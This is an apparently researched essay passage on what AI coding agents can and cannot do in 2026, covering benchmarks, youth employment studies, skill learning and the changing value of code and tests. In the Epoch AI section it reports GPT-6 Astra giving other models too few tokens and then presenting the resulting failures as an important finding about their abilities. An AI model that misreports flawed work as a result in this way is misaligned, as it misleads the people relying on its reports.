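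Throwaway code also suits some jobs much better than others. A bank, for example, has to calculate interest by the same rule every day, and an auditor has to be able to read that rule. Running a correct program costs almost nothing, while asking a model to work out each account afresh would cost more and might not always give the same answer. The agents that rebuilt compilers and databases were likewise writing programs for people to keep.

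Cao also presents evidence against the strong version of his claim. Scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% on EvoClaw, a benchmark in which agents keep developing the same project. He expects reliable autonomous development to take several more years of research. By the end of the paper, he says that software engineering is "growing into something larger", a much milder claim than his title. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) takes a similar position, describing an "agentic engineer" who works alongside the traditional kind.

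A more convincing version of the idea is that engineers will build the process that makes software. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026) calls such a process a "software engine", a team of agents that turns requirements into programs. People would design and test the engine as they now do a product. Carlini already worked somewhat like this when he improved the harness and the tests and left the compiler's code to his agents.

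Software development would still need experts even if AI could reproduce complex, well-tested software. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) argues that agents make human effort less scarce but leave the other constraints on software development in place. Verkor, whose system designed a processor in 12 hours, thinks a production-ready chip would still take 5 to 10 human experts.

### Why ordinary work is harder than reproduction

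Much of engineers' work is changing software that their employer already has. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten such tasks, set in private code that the company licensed from other businesses. In September, the company gave eight combinations of model and harness eight attempts each at every task.

Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts (38.8%), GPT-6 Astra in 27 (33.8%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 13 (16.2%). The top two models differ by only four attempts, and ten tasks are too few to rank them reliably or to represent company work in general. Still, all three scores are far below GPT-6 Astra's result on Zero2Repo, where it rebuilt 15 of 17 projects.

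One task shows what makes the work difficult. The agent has to fix a billing service that has been sending invoices without tax. Some businesses that use the billing service set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the customer's address, and some charge no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the billing service must report the problem but still send the invoice. Once an invoice is settled, the billing service must report the sale to the tax service.

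If the agent checks for exemptions only in the code that contacts the tax service, invoices from businesses that use that service will be right, but a business that sets its own rate will still charge tax to its exempt customers. To avoid this error, the agent has to notice that the exemption applies to every business, which the request mentions in half a sentence.

An agent rebuilding the bioinformatics toolkit gotree can run the original whenever it is unsure. An agent fixing a billing service has no correct version to run, and if it compared its new version with the old one, the repair would show up as an error. It has to change some of the program's behaviour and preserve the rest, without a complete list of what to change and what to keep. Specific Labs says that every behaviour its tests require is either stated or reasonably discoverable, so the agent doesn't have to guess, but it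 does have to discover a lot.

Unfamiliar code may add to the difficulty. The data vendor Mercor reports scores on a public bug-fixing benchmark and on its own extended version. Fable 5 drops from 95.9% on the public version to 78.7% on the extended one, and Opus 5 drops from 93.5% to 82.0%. Some of the drop may come from the models having memorized public problems, but the extended version may also be harder.

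Models also struggle when no automatic test can measure the quality of their work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and judged the results as they would an employee's. According to Epoch AI, the October round used six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the criteria.

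Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because they would have rejected or sent back the same work from a person. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The experiment ran without crashing, so only someone who doubted the result would have caught the mistake.

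Newer models didn't change this conclusion. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although the two in the title lead its overall index of AI capabilities. Many of Epoch AI's tasks aren't programming, and the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. The results are therefore better evidence about an engineer's decisions over what to build or measure than about writing code.

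These limits are easing too. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a similar trend for freelance projects ranging from architecture to web apps. When its index first appeared, the best agent matched or beat a paid professional on 2.5% of the projects. Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%, partly because of a better harness.

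### Are young programmers losing jobs?

The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records covering several million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) divides occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, at 89% of its starting level instead of 110%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

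Companies seem to have made this change by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology companies and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry can't fully explain it. The 19% figure covers many kinds of work, so it doesn't measure what has happened to programmers.

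Education is the biggest complication. Before any adjustment, young people's employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The payroll records can't show whether graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI or because AI does the kind of work that graduates do.

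Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation in an earlier version of the study "flawed". In the August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that employment trends in the two kinds of occupation already differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. They describe the gap as an early warning and do not claim that AI caused it.

Canadian data show a broadly similar pattern. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. According to a summary by redim.ca, employment in jobs that involve a lot of coding also grew, but the growth was concentrated among people aged 30 to 49, and employment of coders under 30 stagnated. In the American payroll records, total employment grew by about 6%,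 and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, while young workers in exposed jobs fell behind. The Canadian figures end six months earlier, so they miss a period in which the American gap kept growing.

The Bank of Canada also finds that the risk of unemployment has risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019, mostly because people without a job take longer to find one, more than because of layoffs.

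French evidence is mostly about what companies expect. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a 2026 study by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that nobody can yet determine the total effect on jobs. It reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, and warns that some companies blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons.

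None of these studies isolates the effect of agents that can rebuild whole programs. Most of the data also predate the autumn's models, so any effect of those models on hiring would barely show yet.

### Will programmers still learn to check AI's work?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Fixing a failing test by following the documentation mostly takes codified knowledge, and companies often give this work to beginners. It takes more experience to realise that a database's tests are weak evidence that it will survive a power cut if they run with its disk-writing safeguards switched off.

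If companies stop hiring for the simpler work, fewer people will gain the experience needed for the harder work. Each company has little reason to prevent this, because it would have to pay for training beginners who may then leave for a competitor.

Programmers who do get hired might also learn less if they rely on AI. Luu had to study board-game programs because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 kept making mistakes that he needed to recognise. Someone using a model that gets the techniques right has less reason to learn them. But the project did teach Luu something about a field he would probably never have entered without AI.

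Employment figures can't settle this. A good experiment would have programmers learn an unfamiliar library, with a randomly chosen half allowed to use AI, and later have everyone work without it. That later work should include finding faults in existing code as well as writing new code, since checking code is the skill engineers will need most if agents write it.

The AI group's output during the lesson would be poor evidence of learning. The high-school students who designed chips with a chat assistant had designs ready for manufacture within 90 minutes, but this doesn't show what they could have designed alone the next day.

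### What are code and tests worth now?

A company's code used to protect it from competitors partly because recreating it was so expensive. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $8,000 to $68,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. A competitor that can get a working copy for a few hundred dollars won't pay tens of thousands for the original code, whatever it cost to write.

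The code is only part of what makes a software business valuable, though. Lattner expects competitive advantage to move from isolated codebases to how well a company runs its product, how quickly it makes improvements, and the community around the product. The rewrites of PostgreSQL and Bun fit this view. Both passed the original tests, but only the Bun rewrite, by Bun's own team, has clearly reached many users.

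Cheap reproduction can also make old code more useful to its owner. The code contains thousands of decisions about odd cases, and an agent can now carry these into a new language at a cost many companies could afford. Lattner says that AI makes a well-documented program much easier to extend, while a badly organised one can become incomprehensible faster than before. Two programs that behave identically could therefore differ greatly in value depending on how well they are documented and organised.

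Tests become more valuable because an agent can use them to check its own work. Tests of what a program does, like Bun's, still work after a rewrite in another language, but tests that call internal functions are less useful because those functions may no longer exist.

A good test suite also helps competitors. The developers of tldraw joked about hiding their tests, but a company might seriously consider it. Hiding the tests would do little to protect open-source software, since agents can write new ones from the source code, as they did for ProgramBench. It would protect closed software somewhat better, because a competitor who buys the program can run it on any input but has to work out which inputs are worth trying.

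For a company replacing an old system, saving the tests may be more urgent than saving the code. Engineers can have agents run the system on years of real inputs and record its outputs, but only while it still works. After they shut it down, any odd case they didn't record will be much harder to recover, especially if the source code is missing too.
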